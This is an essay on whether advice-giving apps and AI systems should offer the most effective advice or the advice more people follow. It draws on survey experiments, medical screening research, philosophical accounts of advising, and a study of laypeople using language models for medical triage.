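# Responsibility for the quality of advice when an algorithm cannot control whether users follow it

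## The choice between better advice and advice that more people follow

Many apps and AI systems give advice that users are free to ignore. Navigation apps suggest routes, investment services suggest portfolios, and health apps suggest diets and exercise, often based on data about how earlier users fared. Designers of these systems face a problem that human advisers have long known. The advice most likely to work is sometimes advice that few people will follow, and more people would follow a gentler version that helps each of them less.

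Suppose an exercise app can offer 100 new users one of two plans for getting fit enough to run for half an hour. The strict plan asks for five sessions a week. Twenty users will follow it, and it works for 80% of them, or 16 users. The easy plan asks for two sessions a week. Sixty users will follow it, and it works for 30% of them, or 18 users. Nobody who ignores the advice gets fit. The easy plan therefore produces two more successes, but a user who would follow whichever plan they were given has a far better chance with the strict one.

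Advice here means a recommendation that the user is free to accept or reject, unlike an order or an automatic setting. *Uptake* means following the advice, and the *adoption rate* is the share of users who follow it, which is 20% for the strict plan and 60% for the easy one. *Efficacy* is how well the advice works for those who follow it, which is 80% for the strict plan and 30% for the easy one. The *population benefit* is the total good the advice does across everyone who receives it, whether or not they follow it. If getting fit is the only good that counts, the population benefit equals the number of users times the adoption rate times the efficacy.

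In *Good for the Many or Best for the Few?*, Dove, Balestra and colleagues (2020) named the two options. *Goal-directed advice* is more likely to achieve the user's goal if followed, but fewer users follow it. More users follow *adoption-directed advice*, but it is less likely to achieve the goal for each of them. Both terms are comparative. The strict plan is goal-directed compared with the easy one, but it would be adoption-directed compared with a plan that has two sessions a day. Dove and colleagues also assume that either kind of advice leaves the user better off than no advice, as it does in the example.

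The advice that works best is often also the advice most people follow, so there is no choice to make. Dove and colleagues suggest that the two differ when good advice looks wrong or too hard. A driver may think a longer route is a mistake even when it is quicker in traffic, and a complete change of diet can seem impossible to manage.

Choosing the easy plan, with 18 expected successes, over the strict plan, with 16, helps some users at the expense of others. A *committed user* is one who would follow the strict plan if the app offered it, and the example has 20 of them. Suppose they would also follow the easy plan, and that it would work for 30% of them, as it does for its other followers. Then 16 of them succeed with the strict plan and only 6 with the easy one. The easy plan's other 40 followers, who would have ignored the strict plan, add 12 successes. The easy plan therefore leads by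 two because it gains twelve successes among these users and loses ten among committed users. The lead is also fragile, since the strict plan would be ahead, with 18.4 expected successes, if 23 users followed it instead of 20.

Real uptake is usually partial, unlike the yes or no in this example. Choi, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Do People Follow AI Advice?*, asked 400 South Korean employees to divide a hypothetical pension balance among eleven products, showed them a portfolio recommended by an AI model, and let them revise their choices. Of the 81% who revised, nearly all moved towards the recommendation, but they made only about half of the recommended change. For a plan with several steps, *adherence* is how fully or how often a user follows the advice. Someone who runs three of the five weekly sessions has taken up the strict plan and partly adheres to it. Partial adherence is common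 in medicine. Grand-Clément and Pauphilet (2022), in *The Best Decisions Are Not the Best Advice*, cite the World Health Organization's observation that long-term adherence to treatment for chronic illness is as low as 50%. A figure such as "80% efficacy" therefore means little without a definition of how much of the plan a user must complete to count as having followed it.

### Predicting who will follow

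Doctors and teachers faced this choice long before apps existed. A piano teacher may believe an hour of scales a day would be best but assign twenty minutes because she expects the pupil to play only that much. Bowel cancer screening is a well-documented medical example. According to Brenner and Hoffmeister's *Effective Colorectal Cancer Screening* (2026), colonoscopy, an examination of the bowel with a camera, is the most reliable way to detect cancers and their precursors. But patients must first have their bowel thoroughly cleansed, and a stool test is much less demanding. The review *Addressing Cancer Screening Disparities in Little Haiti, Miami, USA* summarises a 2012 meta-analysis by Hassan and colleagues of 14 studies and 197,910 people. The meta-analysis found that people were about two thirds as likely to go through with an endoscopic examination (one that uses a camera) as with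 a stool test, but that endoscopy detected far more of the advanced growths that screening is meant to catch.

The pattern does not hold everywhere, so an adviser who assumes that the demanding option will put people off can be wrong. In the pilot trial *Virtual colonoscopy, optical colonoscopy, or fecal occult blood testing*, 80% of the patients assigned to colonoscopy completed it, compared with 64% of those assigned to a stool test. However, the trial stopped early, and people who join a trial may be more willing than most to complete a test.

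Cancer specialists have a saying in favor of tests that more people will take, that the "best test is the one that gets done", and a stock reply, that tests also need to be done well. Both appear in *Estimating the impact of differential adherence*, a simulation study of stool-based screening. When the researchers assumed imperfect instead of perfect adherence, the recommended strategy changed from a yearly test for blood in the stool to a DNA-based stool test every two years. Medical researchers call the effect of a treatment under ideal conditions its efficacy and its effect in ordinary practice its effectiveness. The strict exercise plan, for example, works for 80% of those who follow it but only 16% of those who receive it.

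A doctor mostly has to guess which patients will follow through, but a system with records of many earlier users can estimate it. Dove and colleagues point out that designers could use the techniques that predict whether advice will succeed to predict whether users will adopt it. Mamun, Cook and Ghasemzadeh (2025), in *AIMI*, use smartphone sensors and a patient's medication history to estimate how likely the patient is to forget a prescribed dose. At the warehouses of the Chinese retailer Alibaba, Sun, Zhang and colleagues (2022), in *Predicting human discretion to adjust algorithmic prescription*, found that workers departed from the packing algorithm's instructions for 5.8% of packages. The researchers then predicted which instructions workers were likely to override, and adjusted them. In a randomised field experiment, this reduced the rate at which workers switched to a larger box from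 29.5% to 23.8% for the targeted packages, and reduced their average packing time by 4.5%. The same method would work on an exercise app's records, although a packer on a shift is not pursuing a goal of his own in the way a runner is.

Low uptake can also show that the advice was poor. Google's route planner learns from the routes people take, and *World scale inverse reinforcement learning in Google Maps* (Barnes, 2023) describes a change that raised the share of journeys exactly matching the suggested route by 16% for drivers and 24% for riders of two-wheelers, relative to the earlier system. In one example, from Nottingham in England, Google Maps had treated a road with a large gate as private and sent drivers on a longer detour. Drivers regularly ignored the suggestion and took the road, and they were right to, because the gate was almost never closed.

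A designer who doesn't record whether users follow the advice risks the opposite mistake. If the records showed only who had received the strict plan, they would contain 16 successes in 100, and the plan would look nearly useless even though it works for four in five of the people who follow it. *Revealing Treatment Non-Adherence Bias in Clinical Machine Learning Using Large Language Models* (2025) deals with this error in models trained on patient records, where a prescription doesn't prove that the patient took the drug. The paper tests models that predict whether a patient's blood pressure will be normal at the second visit. It tests them only on patients who followed their treatment, because a doctor choosing a treatment wants to know its effect when taken.

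Once a system can estimate uptake, somebody has to decide what to do with the estimate. The decision is easy to see in the gym-workout recommender that Rosema, Torkamaan and Mansoury (2026), in *Personalized Recommender Systems for Gym Workouts*, trained on simulated users. The system learns by trial and error to put together sessions of eight exercises that earn a high score. In one version the score depends on the session as suggested. In the other, simulated users may skip exercises, and the score depends on the part they complete, multiplied by the fraction completed:

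final score = (exercises completed ÷ 8) × quality of the completed session

An ambitious session whose completed part rates 0.9 scores only 0.45 if the user finishes just four exercises, so it loses to a plainer session that rates 0.6 and that the user completes. Rosema and colleagues report that training for completion made the recommendations more attentive to adherence but could make them worse in other respects, such as the quality of the prescribed sets and weights. Because the users were simulated, this is weak evidence of how people behave in a gym. It does show that adherence influences the advice through a term in the score, which the designers can include or leave out.

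*Learning to Make Adherence-Aware Advice* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2023) describes a system that learns how likely a person is to follow its advice and can stay silent when advice matters little. *Causal DAG-Guided Reinforcement Learning for Long-Term Physical Activity Maintenance* (Liu, Cho and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that decides twice a day whether to send someone a suggestion to be active. The model separates two effects of a suggestion. It may improve how the person feels about exercise, and it may add to the burden of using the app, so that the person finds the app less useful and engages with it less in later weeks. Data from an earlier trial give the system a starting point for each new participant.

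An algorithm influences uptake if it makes users more or less likely to follow its advice, but it controls uptake only if it settles whether they do. *People readily follow personal advice from AI* (Luettgau, Cheung and colleagues, 2025) reports a British trial with 2,302 participants. Some discussed their health, career or relationships with the language model GPT-4o for twenty minutes, and two to three weeks later about 75% of them said they had followed its advice. The figure was 77.7% where the model had personal information about the user and 73.6% where it did not, so personalisation had some influence, but more than a fifth of users still did not follow the advice. These figures are self-reported, and even in the comparison group, who had talked about hobbies, 59.5% reported following advice. Although most users said they followed the personal advice, it did no more for their well-being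 in the longer run than the casual conversation did for the comparison group.

In *People prefer AI to human advice in multi-turn conversations* (2026), participants entered a lottery for a real prize of £97 and decided how much of it they would give to charity. Some decided after a conversation with ChatGPT, some after one with another person, and some with no adviser. They preferred the AI's advice to the human's, but neither changed their decisions. This does not contradict the earlier result, because splitting a prize with a charity is a different kind of decision from fixing a career problem. Together, the two results suggest caution about measuring uptake by how much people like an adviser or whether they say they followed its advice.

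### Responsibility for advice and for results

The word "responsible" has two senses that matter for an adviser. *Responsibility for a task* is a duty to do something well, which holds whatever happens afterwards. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Responsibility* gives the example of a doctor who is responsible for prescribing the right drugs and a patient who is responsible for taking them correctly. *Responsibility for an outcome* is being answerable, and perhaps to blame, for what resulted. The developers of the exercise app have the task of offering a sound plan. Whether they must answer for a user who skipped half the sessions and never got fit is a question about the outcome. They might do the task well and still see most users fail, or do it carelessly and see a few succeed by luck. The two senses are connected, since people usually blame someone for a bad result when that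 person neglected a duty that could have prevented it.

One view is that those who provide advice cannot control whether users follow it, but can control how good it is and are responsible for that. In the 2020 experiment, Dove and colleagues asked people which kind of advice an app should show and why. One participant, judging which of two investment plans it would be more ethical to offer, wrote that the app cannot control who follows its advice "but they can control the quality of that advice", and so chose the plan more likely to help "a committed client". Applied to the exercise app, this reasoning favours the strict plan. The participant's reason was a single 44-word sentence in an online survey, not a worked-out theory. It does not use the word "responsible", and "they" could mean the app or the people who make it.

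Another view is that advice should be judged by its benefit to the whole population, with each success counting the same whether the user was committed or would have followed only the easy plan. On this view the easy plan is better, because in the figures above it leads to 18 successes rather than 16.

Another rival view is that users should decide for themselves which plan to attempt, rather than have the designers' standard of quality or a count of successes decide it. An app built on this view would tell the 100 users what each of the two plans demands and how often it works, then let them choose.

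## What people prefer, and the reasons they give

In a 2020 experiment, Dove and colleagues asked people which kind of advice an app should show, and about four in five chose goal-directed advice. This is still the most direct evidence on the question, but it is harder to interpret than it looks because goal-directed advice produced slightly more successes in total at the odds participants saw.

### The 2020 experiment

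Dove and colleagues recruited 1,589 adults in the United States through Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website where people do small tasks for pay. Each participant earned 65 cents for about five minutes' work and chose once between two app screens, one showing goal-directed advice and the other adoption-directed advice.

The researchers randomly assigned each person to one of four scenarios. In the first, a driver in an unfamiliar place wants to catch a flight, and the quicker route means doubling back and driving much further. In the second, a novice investor is planning for retirement after a bad year on the stock market. In the third, a first-time runner wants to finish a 5 km race in under 26 minutes. In the fourth, someone who has just had a medical checkup wants to live more healthily, and a health app could set either strict rules for diet and exercise or looser targets.

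Participants were also randomly assigned one of three roles. "Developers" said what they would show the user, and "users" said what they would want to see. The third group said which screen would be "more ethical advice to give to the user". The researchers left "ethical" undefined so that people would apply their own idea of it.

Both screens came with odds of adoption and success. In the wide-gap version, 15% of users would follow the goal-directed advice, and 90% of those who did would succeed. For the adoption-directed advice, 90% would follow it and 15% of those would succeed. In the narrow-gap version, the goal-directed advice had 45% adoption and a 60% success rate among followers, while the adoption-directed advice had 60% adoption and a 45% success rate. In both versions, a user who followed neither piece of advice had a 1% chance of success.

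Dove and colleagues analysed the answers of 817 people, after excluding those who failed checks on attention and understanding. Of these, 658 (80.5%) chose goal-directed advice. The share was 89.6% for route planning, 80.6% for investment, and 74.5% for both healthier living and race training. It was statistically significantly higher for route planning than for each of the other scenarios. The share did not differ significantly between roles. It was 83.0% among those judging what was more ethical, 80.3% among users and 78.3% among developers.

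The size of the gap made no detectable difference either. For a committed user, getting the adoption-directed advice instead lowers the chance of success by 75 percentage points in the wide-gap version and by 15 in the narrow one. The larger loss may have strengthened some participants' preference for the goal-directed advice, but the wide gap also increases the number of users who ignore that advice, and these effects may have cancelled out. Many participants may also have applied a simple rule, such as "show the advice that works best", without weighing the figures.

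### The reasons participants gave

Nearly all the participants wrote a short explanation of their choice, averaging 24 words. Dove and colleagues grouped the explanations into themes but did not publish how many people gave each reason. The 80.5% therefore does not show how many people think an adviser is responsible for the quality of its advice because that quality is what it can control. Some people who chose goal-directed advice did reason this way. One wrote that the point of investment advice is to achieve the goal, and that individuals decide for themselves whether to follow it. Others wanted to reward people who can stick to a demanding plan, or thought that correct advice would earn the app a good reputation.

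Those who chose adoption-directed advice often said it would benefit more people. A participant in the investment scenario thought it useful to get more people to consider their goals at all, "even if they fall short". Another participant would rather have many people take some steps towards a healthier life than have fewer people live completely healthily. In the developer role, some people wanted a large user base quickly so that the business would be viable.

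Some people on each side did not accept the trade-off between quality and adoption as the researchers had described it, so they were not choosing between the two. One supporter of the adoption-directed investment plan objected to "placing all your eggs in one basket" and preferred to spread the risk. That person seems to have thought the adoption-directed plan was the better investment, whatever the stated odds. Some participants on the other side thought a detailed plan with specific targets would be easier to follow through on, although the researchers had told them that fewer people would follow it.

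Some participants did not answer from the role they were assigned. One, whose task was to judge which advice was more ethical, wrote, "I don't care whether others are willing to put in the effort - I am." Another, in the role of developer, said the goal-directed plan appealed to them because they almost always reach their goals. Both answered as if they were the user. If many others did the same, that would help explain why the three roles produced similar results, and the 83% in the ethical role would be weaker evidence of a moral judgement than it appears.

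### Nearly equal totals

With the wide-gap odds, the two pieces of advice lead to almost the same number of successes, even though the choice seems to be between likely success for a few people and some help for a great many. The adoption rate and efficacy of one are swapped in the other, so multiplying them gives the same product. The totals differ only because people who ignore the advice still have a 1% chance of success. The figures for 10,000 users are as follows.

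| Odds and advice | Successes among followers | Successes among non-followers | Total | Share of all users |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wide gap, goal-directed | 1,350 | 85 | 1,435 | 14.35% |
| Wide gap, adoption-directed | 1,350 | 10 | 1,360 | 13.6% |
| Narrow gap, goal-directed | 2,700 | 55 | 2,755 | 27.55% |
| Narrow gap, adoption-directed | 2,700 | 40 | 2,740 | 27.4% |

Goal-directed advice does slightly better in both versions. People would choose it whether they cared only about the total number of people who fully reach their goal or only about committed users, so their choices in the experiment don't show which one they cared about.

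Dove and colleagues interpret their result differently. They suggest that most participants focused on the users able to follow the advice rather than on the wider population. They compare this with moral dilemmas in which people reject a choice that is worse for an individual even though it is better for the population. Participants may well have focused on committed users, as some of their explanations suggest. But the adoption-directed advice did not produce more full successes across the population, so the majority who rejected it did not have to put committed users ahead of a greater total.

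The comparison with moral dilemmas has another weakness. Dove and colleagues cite *The social dilemma of autonomous vehicles* (Bonnefon, Shariff and Rahwan, 2015), which found a wide gap between what people consider moral in a self-driving car and what they want for themselves. In one of its surveys, with 182 participants, 76% thought it more moral for a car to sacrifice its one passenger than to kill ten pedestrians. In another, participants rated how likely they were to buy a car on a scale up to 100. The median was 50 for a car that always protected its passengers and 19 for one that would sacrifice them and a family member to save more people. In the advice experiment, by contrast, the answers were nearly the same in the ethical role and the user role.

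A person concerned with total benefit could still prefer adoption-directed advice, mainly because of partial benefits. A runner who finishes in 27 minutes has missed the target but is much fitter than before, and counting such gains can reverse the ranking of the two options. Dove and colleagues note that partial success was possible in every scenario except route planning, where the driver either catches the flight or misses it. Goal-directed advice was most popular in that scenario, and nobody there defended adoption-directed advice by appealing to wider benefits.

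This fits the idea that partial benefits explain much of the minority's choice, but the other scenarios fit it less well. People cited wider benefits fairly often for investment and healthier living and less often for race training, yet the minority was as large for race training as for healthier living, and larger than for investment. Familiarity may also matter, as Dove and colleagues suggest, since many people have already learned from route planners that a longer route can be quicker.

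### Other explanations for the majority

People might prefer goal-directed advice because they favour large benefits for a few over small benefits for many, whether or not anyone is free to refuse. *Distributional dilemmas in health policy*, a study of health care decision-makers, offers some support for this. When programmes had similar overall gains but spread them very differently, the decision-makers clearly favoured large gains for a few people, though a substantial minority found it difficult to choose.

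Other evidence points in the opposite direction. Ubel, DeKay and colleagues (1996), in *Cost-effectiveness analysis in a setting of budget constraints*, described two screening tests for colon cancer to prospective jurors, medical ethicists and experts in medical decision making. For the same money, a health service could give the cheaper test to everyone and save 1,000 lives, or give the more effective test to half the population and save 1,100. Among the jurors, 56% chose the test for everyone, as did 53% of the ethicists and 41% of the experts. Most participants justified giving up the 100 additional lives on grounds of fairness.

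In the screening example, people miss out because a budget excludes half the population, whereas an app offers its strict plan to everyone and some users decline it. It makes sense to object to the first and accept the second, and the participants who said that following advice is up to the individual seem to have had something like this in mind. The comparison is only suggestive, because the studies also differ in what is at stake and whom they asked.

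A less flattering explanation is that people judge help by the proportion of a group who benefit. *The Influence of Proportion Dominance and Global Need Perception on Donations* describes earlier findings that people see more value in helping 10 people out of 11 than 10 out of 1,000, and prefer saving 10 lives out of 10 to saving 11 out of 100. In the wide-gap version of the advice experiment, both kinds of advice produce 1,350 successes, but the goal-directed advice works for 90% of its 1,500 followers and the adoption-directed advice for only 15% of its 9,000. The goal-directed advice therefore looks more effective, even though the totals are equal.

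The proportion effect is weaker when people compare options directly. *Pseudoinefficacy*, a paper on why people feel less satisfaction in helping a child when they know of others they cannot help, cites a study in which the number of lives saved became more important than the proportion when people saw two or more options together. Participants in the advice experiment saw both screens together but had to work out the totals themselves, so the proportion effect could still account for some of the majority.

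### The people left out of the analysis

Dove and colleagues removed 772 of their 1,589 participants, nearly half. Three had not finished or had spent less than a minute on the task, 434 failed an easy question about the scenario, and 444 failed a question about probability. These figures add up to more than 772 because some people failed both questions.

The probability question showed a screen from a different scenario, with advice that gave a 50% chance of success, and asked what proportion of users would follow it. The correct answer was that there was not enough information to say. The researchers wanted to exclude people who thought that a higher chance of success automatically meant a lower adoption rate. But everyone had just seen a choice in which the option with the higher chance of success had the lower adoption rate, with the two percentages swapped between the options. Some people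 may have understood that choice and then applied its pattern to the new case.

The exclusions affect the result. Of the 444 people who failed the probability question, 290 (65.3%) chose goal-directed advice. (The published figure is 65.9%, which would be correct for 440 people.) In the race-training scenario the share was only 54%. These people may have misunderstood the odds or answered carelessly, and careless answers would pull any result towards 50%. About a quarter of them had also failed the attention question.

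Adding the 444 back gives 948 out of 1,261 in favour of goal-directed advice, or 75.2%. Dove and colleagues do not report what the remaining 328 people chose. Even if all of them had preferred adoption-directed advice, about 60% of all recruits would still have chosen goal-directed advice. A majority chose it on any count, but the size of that majority depends on leaving out people who are less comfortable with probabilities, even though they also use apps.

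The exclusions were also uneven, leaving 251 people in the route-planning scenario and between 184 and 196 in each of the others. Each scenario had a different attention question, and the one for route planning may have been easier. Comparisons between scenarios are therefore less reliable than random assignment would normally make them. However, among people who failed the probability question, the share favoring goal-directed advice was also higher for route planning (76.6%) than for investment (60.8%) or race training.

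### A later study with different results

No other group appears to have repeated the experiment by late 2026. The closest study is *Preferences and patterns of response to public health advice* (Nov, Dove and colleagues, 2021), by the same four researchers and two colleagues. The researchers asked 1,061 people, again recruited from Mechanical Turk, what advice public health leaders should give during the COVID-19 pandemic. The strict advice was to wear a mask at all times outside the home and keep six feet away from others. The relaxed advice was to wear a mask in enclosed public spaces where people could not keep their distance.

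Some participants saw the expected number of infections in a city of 10,000 people. With the strict advice, 25% of people would comply. Within a month, 1% of those who complied and 20% of everyone else would catch the virus, for a total of 1,525 infections. With the relaxed advice, 10% of those who complied would catch it. The researchers varied how many people would comply with the relaxed advice, so that it led to more infections than the strict advice, the same number or fewer.

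When total infections were equal, 51.6% chose the strict advice, which is not a significant preference. That share rose to 75% when the relaxed advice would cause 105 more infections and fell to 43.7% when it would cause 105 fewer. Many participants evidently cared about the total when they could see it, but a difference of 105 infections shifted their choices more when it favoured the strict advice.

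Nov and colleagues also gave some participants no figures for infections, and 53.6% of them chose the strict advice, again not a significant preference. The difference from the large majority in 2020 therefore probably has more to do with the setting than with whether participants saw the totals. A mask protects other people as well as its wearer, so a public health official has a reason to care about total compliance that a running coach does not. People may also expect something different from a government than from an app they have chosen to use. At the least, the 2021 results show that a preference for the more effective advice does not carry over to every field.

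In a second study, Nov and colleagues added the option of telling the public about both kinds of advice, along with the likely compliance and infection rates. When all three options led to the same infection rate, 47.2% of participants chose to present both, 24.7% chose the relaxed advice alone, and 28.1% chose the strict advice alone. Participants in the 2020 experiment did not have the option of presenting both, so some who chose the goal-directed screen over the other might have preferred an app that showed users both.

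The single choice between fixed screens also left out much of what real apps do. An app can start with an easy plan and make it harder, or try to persuade more people to follow the demanding one. How well persuasion works is uncertain. In the pension experiment by Choi and colleagues, giving people a written rationale had no detectable effect on how close their final portfolio was to the recommended one.

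A more recent experiment, *Right Advice, Wrong Reasons* (2026), examined which AI advisers people consult. Participants chose an adviser that argued from their own values more often when it supported a different decision than when it agreed with theirs, by a margin of 8.3%. This suggests that people who ask for advice often want something other than the option they already favour, though it is not evidence of how often they follow the advice.

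### What a majority preference can show

Even a large and well-measured majority would not settle what an app ought to do. Most people can be wrong about a moral question, and the respondents here may have been answering several different ones. Public opinion might still matter. In *From public preferences to ethical policy*, Savulescu, Kahane and Gyngell (2019) discuss surveys about how self-driving cars should behave in collisions. They argue that such preferences should influence design only after screening for bias, and only as far as they match major ethical theories. In *Collective Reflective Equilibrium in Practice (CREP) and controversial novel technologies*, Savulescu, Gyngell and Kahane (2021) hold that public preferences cannot directly determine policy but that policymakers should not disregard them.

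The 2020 majority's preference would pass part of this test. Concern for the committed user and concern for the total number of full successes both support goal-directed advice at the odds participants saw, so the preference has respectable moral support. But because the two concerns agree there, the preference gives no guidance for cases where they conflict, such as the choice between the exercise app's strict and easy plans. Bias is harder to rule out. The preference may reflect the proportion effect, or overconfidence, since several participants explained their choice by their own determination. The sample is also a limitation, because, as Dove and colleagues point out, individualism is highly valued in the United States, and people elsewhere might give more weight to shared benefits.

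The survey is better evidence of what people want from an app, because they have some authority on that matter. About 80% of those in the user role wanted to see the goal-directed advice. A company that quietly replaced it with easier advice would go against that wish, which is a reason to at least tell users about the change.

However, people who want to see advice may not follow it. In the wide-gap version, only 15% of users would follow the demanding, goal-directed advice. If about 80% want to see it and participants are typical of those users, more than four fifths of the people who ask for it will not follow it.

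## What makes advice good

Whether advice that nobody follows has failed depends on what the adviser is trying to do and on what "quality" means, since a plan can be good in one respect and poor in another. The question matters if most people who ask for demanding advice will not follow it.

### What advising is for

Philosophers of language treat advising as a *speech act*, something a person does by speaking, such as promising or ordering. The same words, such as "save your money", could be a friend's advice or a parent's order. In *How to Guide with Words*, a study of moral advice, the philosopher Jiwon Kim (2025) argues that the speaker's intention determines which act it is. For Kim, advising means offering someone guidance about what to do or believe, for that person's own sake. An order usually serves the speaker's purposes and often carries a penalty for refusal. If an exercise app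 has no intentions of its own, its developers are the advisers on this account.

Monique Jonas gives advising a similar purpose in *Resentment of Advice and Norms of Advice* (2017). In words that Kim quotes, an adviser supports someone in acting well by "helping her to see what she should do". Jonas's later book, *The Ethics of Advising* (2025), treats advice as help with practical reasoning, the thinking by which people decide how to act. In the 2017 article, Jonas also asks whether an adviser should withhold advice that the other person will probably resent. Developers who expect most users to ignore a strict plan face a milder version of that decision.

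David Archard, another philosopher, thinks an adviser wants more than this. Kim quotes him as writing in 2021 that advice "seeks to induce in the advisee a change of mind", or to strengthen a view the advisee holds only tentatively. On this view, the adviser aims for acceptance. If acceptance means a change of mind, it is not the same as uptake, because a user can be convinced that five runs a week would be best and still stay at home.

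Kim denies that advisers must aim even at having their advice accepted. Someone may say "I would do this, but take it with a grain of salt", or mention a training course as one option among several, without trying to sway the decision. Kim also points out that advisers often withdraw advice when the hearer explains why it is unsuitable, which would be strange if they mainly wanted to prevail. But an adviser who wants a friend to accept a suggestion because it would help also has good reason to drop it on learning that it would not. The cases where the adviser does not try to sway anyone are better evidence, although Archard could reply that mentioning an option is closer to giving information than to advising.

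Kim's view fits some kinds of advice better than others. Kim describes moral advice as an invitation to deliberate, meaning that it gives the hearer reasons to weigh, but concedes that telling a traveller which bus to take typically invites no deliberation. A route planner's suggestions are much like advice about buses, since few drivers want to think about the reasons for each turn. Kim's account fits plans for exercise or retirement savings better, because they involve sacrifices that a user might well want to weigh.

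### Advice that nobody follows

A person may not follow advice because they never hear it, don't recognise it as advice, or understand it and reject it. An exercise app's records could look the same in all three cases, because they would show only that the user did not run. One user may never have opened the notification. Another may have read "our fittest members run five times a week" as a boast about the members. A third may have understood the plan and decided to swim instead.

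If advising aims at acceptance, the adviser has missed that aim with all three users, though the adviser may not be at fault. Kim distinguishes advice that nobody hears, which cannot help anybody decide, from advice that the hearer fails to recognise. The latter can still succeed as an act of advising, provided the adviser was in a position to give it and a competent hearer in normal conditions could have recognised it. Kim imagines a woman of colour who advises her doctoral student to restructure a chapter. He thanks her for the "suggestion", perhaps because of bias. Kim argues that she has still advised him and that the failure is his. By the same test, the line about the fittest members fails if a reasonable user could not tell that it was a recommendation.

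The two philosophers differ most about rejected advice. For Kim, a user who weighs the strict plan and declines it has received what advice is supposed to give. Kim's example is a woman who asks a friend whether to report a colleague's unethical behaviour. The friend advises her to report it, but she stays silent for the sake of her career. She may judge the advice bad at the time and good later, once she sees what her silence has led to. The advice was part of her thinking even though it did not change what she did.

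This makes thinking about advice more important than acting on it, which Kim accepts for moral advice. In Kim's sense, someone who does the right thing only out of blind deference to an adviser has not received good advice. That standard would be odd for navigation, where a driver who follows the quickest route without thinking gets the full benefit.

The disagreement is easier to handle if we distinguish advising badly from advising something bad. A doctor who recommends the right drug in a rush of jargon advises badly, although what she recommends is good. A salesman who clearly explains how to take a useless supplement advises well, but his recommendation is bad. Kim's standard applies to the act of giving advice, not to whether its content is good. It therefore cannot settle the choice between the strict and easy plans, since a user could deliberate just as carefully about either.

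A good result does not show that the advice was good, either. Kim discusses a case from the philosopher Eric Wiland in which a father expects his son to rebel, so he advises the opposite of what he thinks best. The son rejects the advice and does what his father hoped. Kim would call the father's words effective but not good advice, because the father was insincere and did not help his son reason about the choice. The father also recommended the option he thought was worse.

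### Four meanings of quality

One participant in the 2020 experiment wrote that an app can control the quality of its advice but did not explain what quality means. It could mean how well the advice works if followed, what result it will probably have given how likely the user is to follow it, how clear and usable it is, or how well it fits the user's goals. The same two plans can rank differently under these meanings, even for one person. Suppose that Ruth, who uses the exercise app, has a 20% chance of following the strict plan and a 60% chance of following the easy one.

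If quality means efficacy, the strict plan is better, because it works for 80% of the people who follow it and the easy plan works for only 30%. Kim considers a similar standard, on which advice is good if it would help the person in at least one possible world, and rejects it as too permissive. Almost any advice would help somebody in some imaginable situation, so the standard would not show whether it was the right advice in this one. But efficacy is a much stricter test, because the 80% describes people who actually followed the plan, and Ruth could follow it too.

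If quality means the expected result given likely adherence, the easy plan is slightly better, because it gives Ruth an 18% chance of getting fit, compared with 16% for the strict plan. The strict plan's quality in this sense could change from week to week just because Ruth became more or less busy. Designers who train a system on how much of a workout users complete have adopted something close to this definition.

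A harder plan can produce more successes than an easier one if its instructions are clearer. Suppose the strict plan gives a day, a pace and a number of minutes for each run, while the easy plan says only "run a couple of times a week at a comfortable speed". Ruth would know exactly what to do with the strict plan but would have to guess with the easy one. Suppose that 20 of the easy plan's 60 followers guess that it means ten-minute runs, which are too short to do any good. If the plan still works for 30% of the other 40, it produces 12 successes instead of 18, fewer than the strict plan's 16. Stating the number of minutes would recover the six lost successes without changing the plan itself.

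Judging advice by how well it fits the user's goals could again favour the easy plan. The app counts success as running for half an hour, but Ruth may mainly want to sleep better and keep her evenings free for her children. If two short runs a week would do that, the strict plan is very effective, but for a goal she does not much care about. Kim starts from the philosopher Marina Sbisà's definition of good advice as advice that is "apt to help the addressee to achieve or approximate his goals", within the constraints of the situation. Wiland calls advice about how to do something "hypothetical", because it presupposes that the person has the goal in question.

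Philosophers disagree about who should judge this fit. Kim describes Patrick Fleming's view that the person advised is the final judge of whether the advice was good, because that person has to act. The opposing view is that advice is better when there are stronger reasons to do what it recommends, whatever the person thinks of those reasons. The two views agree when users know what they want and understand the options, but differ when, for example, a user with high blood pressure says she only wants to look good at a wedding.

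### Accurate models and the people who use them

Of the four meanings, clarity is the most doubtful as a part of quality. If a doctor prescribes the right drug in terrible handwriting, someone might say that the advice was excellent and only its delivery was poor. Experiments with language models show how much can depend on delivery.

In *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public* (2026), Bean, Payne and colleagues asked 1,298 adults in the United Kingdom to assess medical scenarios as if they were at home. Three doctors wrote ten scenarios and agreed on the best course of action for each, on a five-point scale from self-care to calling an ambulance. Four other doctors listed the conditions each scenario might involve. The researchers randomly assigned participants to use one of three language models (GPT-4o, Llama 3 or Command R+) or, in the control group, whatever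 they would normally use, which was mostly an internet search or their own knowledge. Participants then chose a course of action and named the conditions they had considered. Each group supplied 600 responses.

The researchers also gave the full scenarios directly to the models, without a human user.

| | GPT-4o | Llama 3 | Command R+ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model alone names a relevant condition | 94.7% | 99.2% | 90.8% |
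| Model mentions one in conversation with a participant | 65.7% | 67.0% | 73.2% |
| Assisted participant names one in the final answer | under 34.5% | under 34.5% | under 34.5% |
| Model alone chooses the right course of action | 64.7% | 48.8% | 55.5% |
| Assisted participant chooses the right course of action | under 44.2% | under 44.2% | under 44.2% |

People who used a model did no better than the control group at choosing what to do and worse at identifying relevant conditions. The control group's odds of naming one were 1.76 times higher. Command R+ was the least accurate of the three models at naming conditions without a user, but it mentioned a relevant condition most often in conversation. The differences between models in conversation were small enough to be due to chance.

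Averaged over the three models, the share of cases in which a relevant condition came up fell from about 95% to 69% when a person described the symptoms. Users rejecting good advice cannot explain this drop, because no relevant condition came up in those conversations. In 16 of the 30 transcripts that Bean and colleagues read, the user's first message left out important information, and only seven of those users supplied it later. Doctors ask questions because patients often do not know which symptoms matter. The models also made errors of their own. When two users described symptoms of a bleed around the brain in very similar words, the model told one to seek emergency care and the other to lie down in a dark room.

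A second loss, of at least 34 percentage points, came between the conversation and the participant's answer. Users sometimes passed over a correct suggestion, apparently more from confusion than unwillingness. The models mentioned an average of 2.21 conditions per conversation, of which 34.0% were correct. Participants listed an average of 1.33, of which 38.7% were correct, so their selections were only slightly more accurate than the models' suggestions. They also had little reason to avoid the right answer, since the scenarios were imaginary and choosing the ambulance cost them nothing.

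That makes these participants resemble committed users, which is a good reason to count usability as part of quality. If two services have the same medical knowledge, but one asks about a stiff neck and puts the most likely explanation first, people who are trying to get the right answer will do better with that one. Defining quality by medical knowledge alone would leave out usability, which users need and designers can improve.

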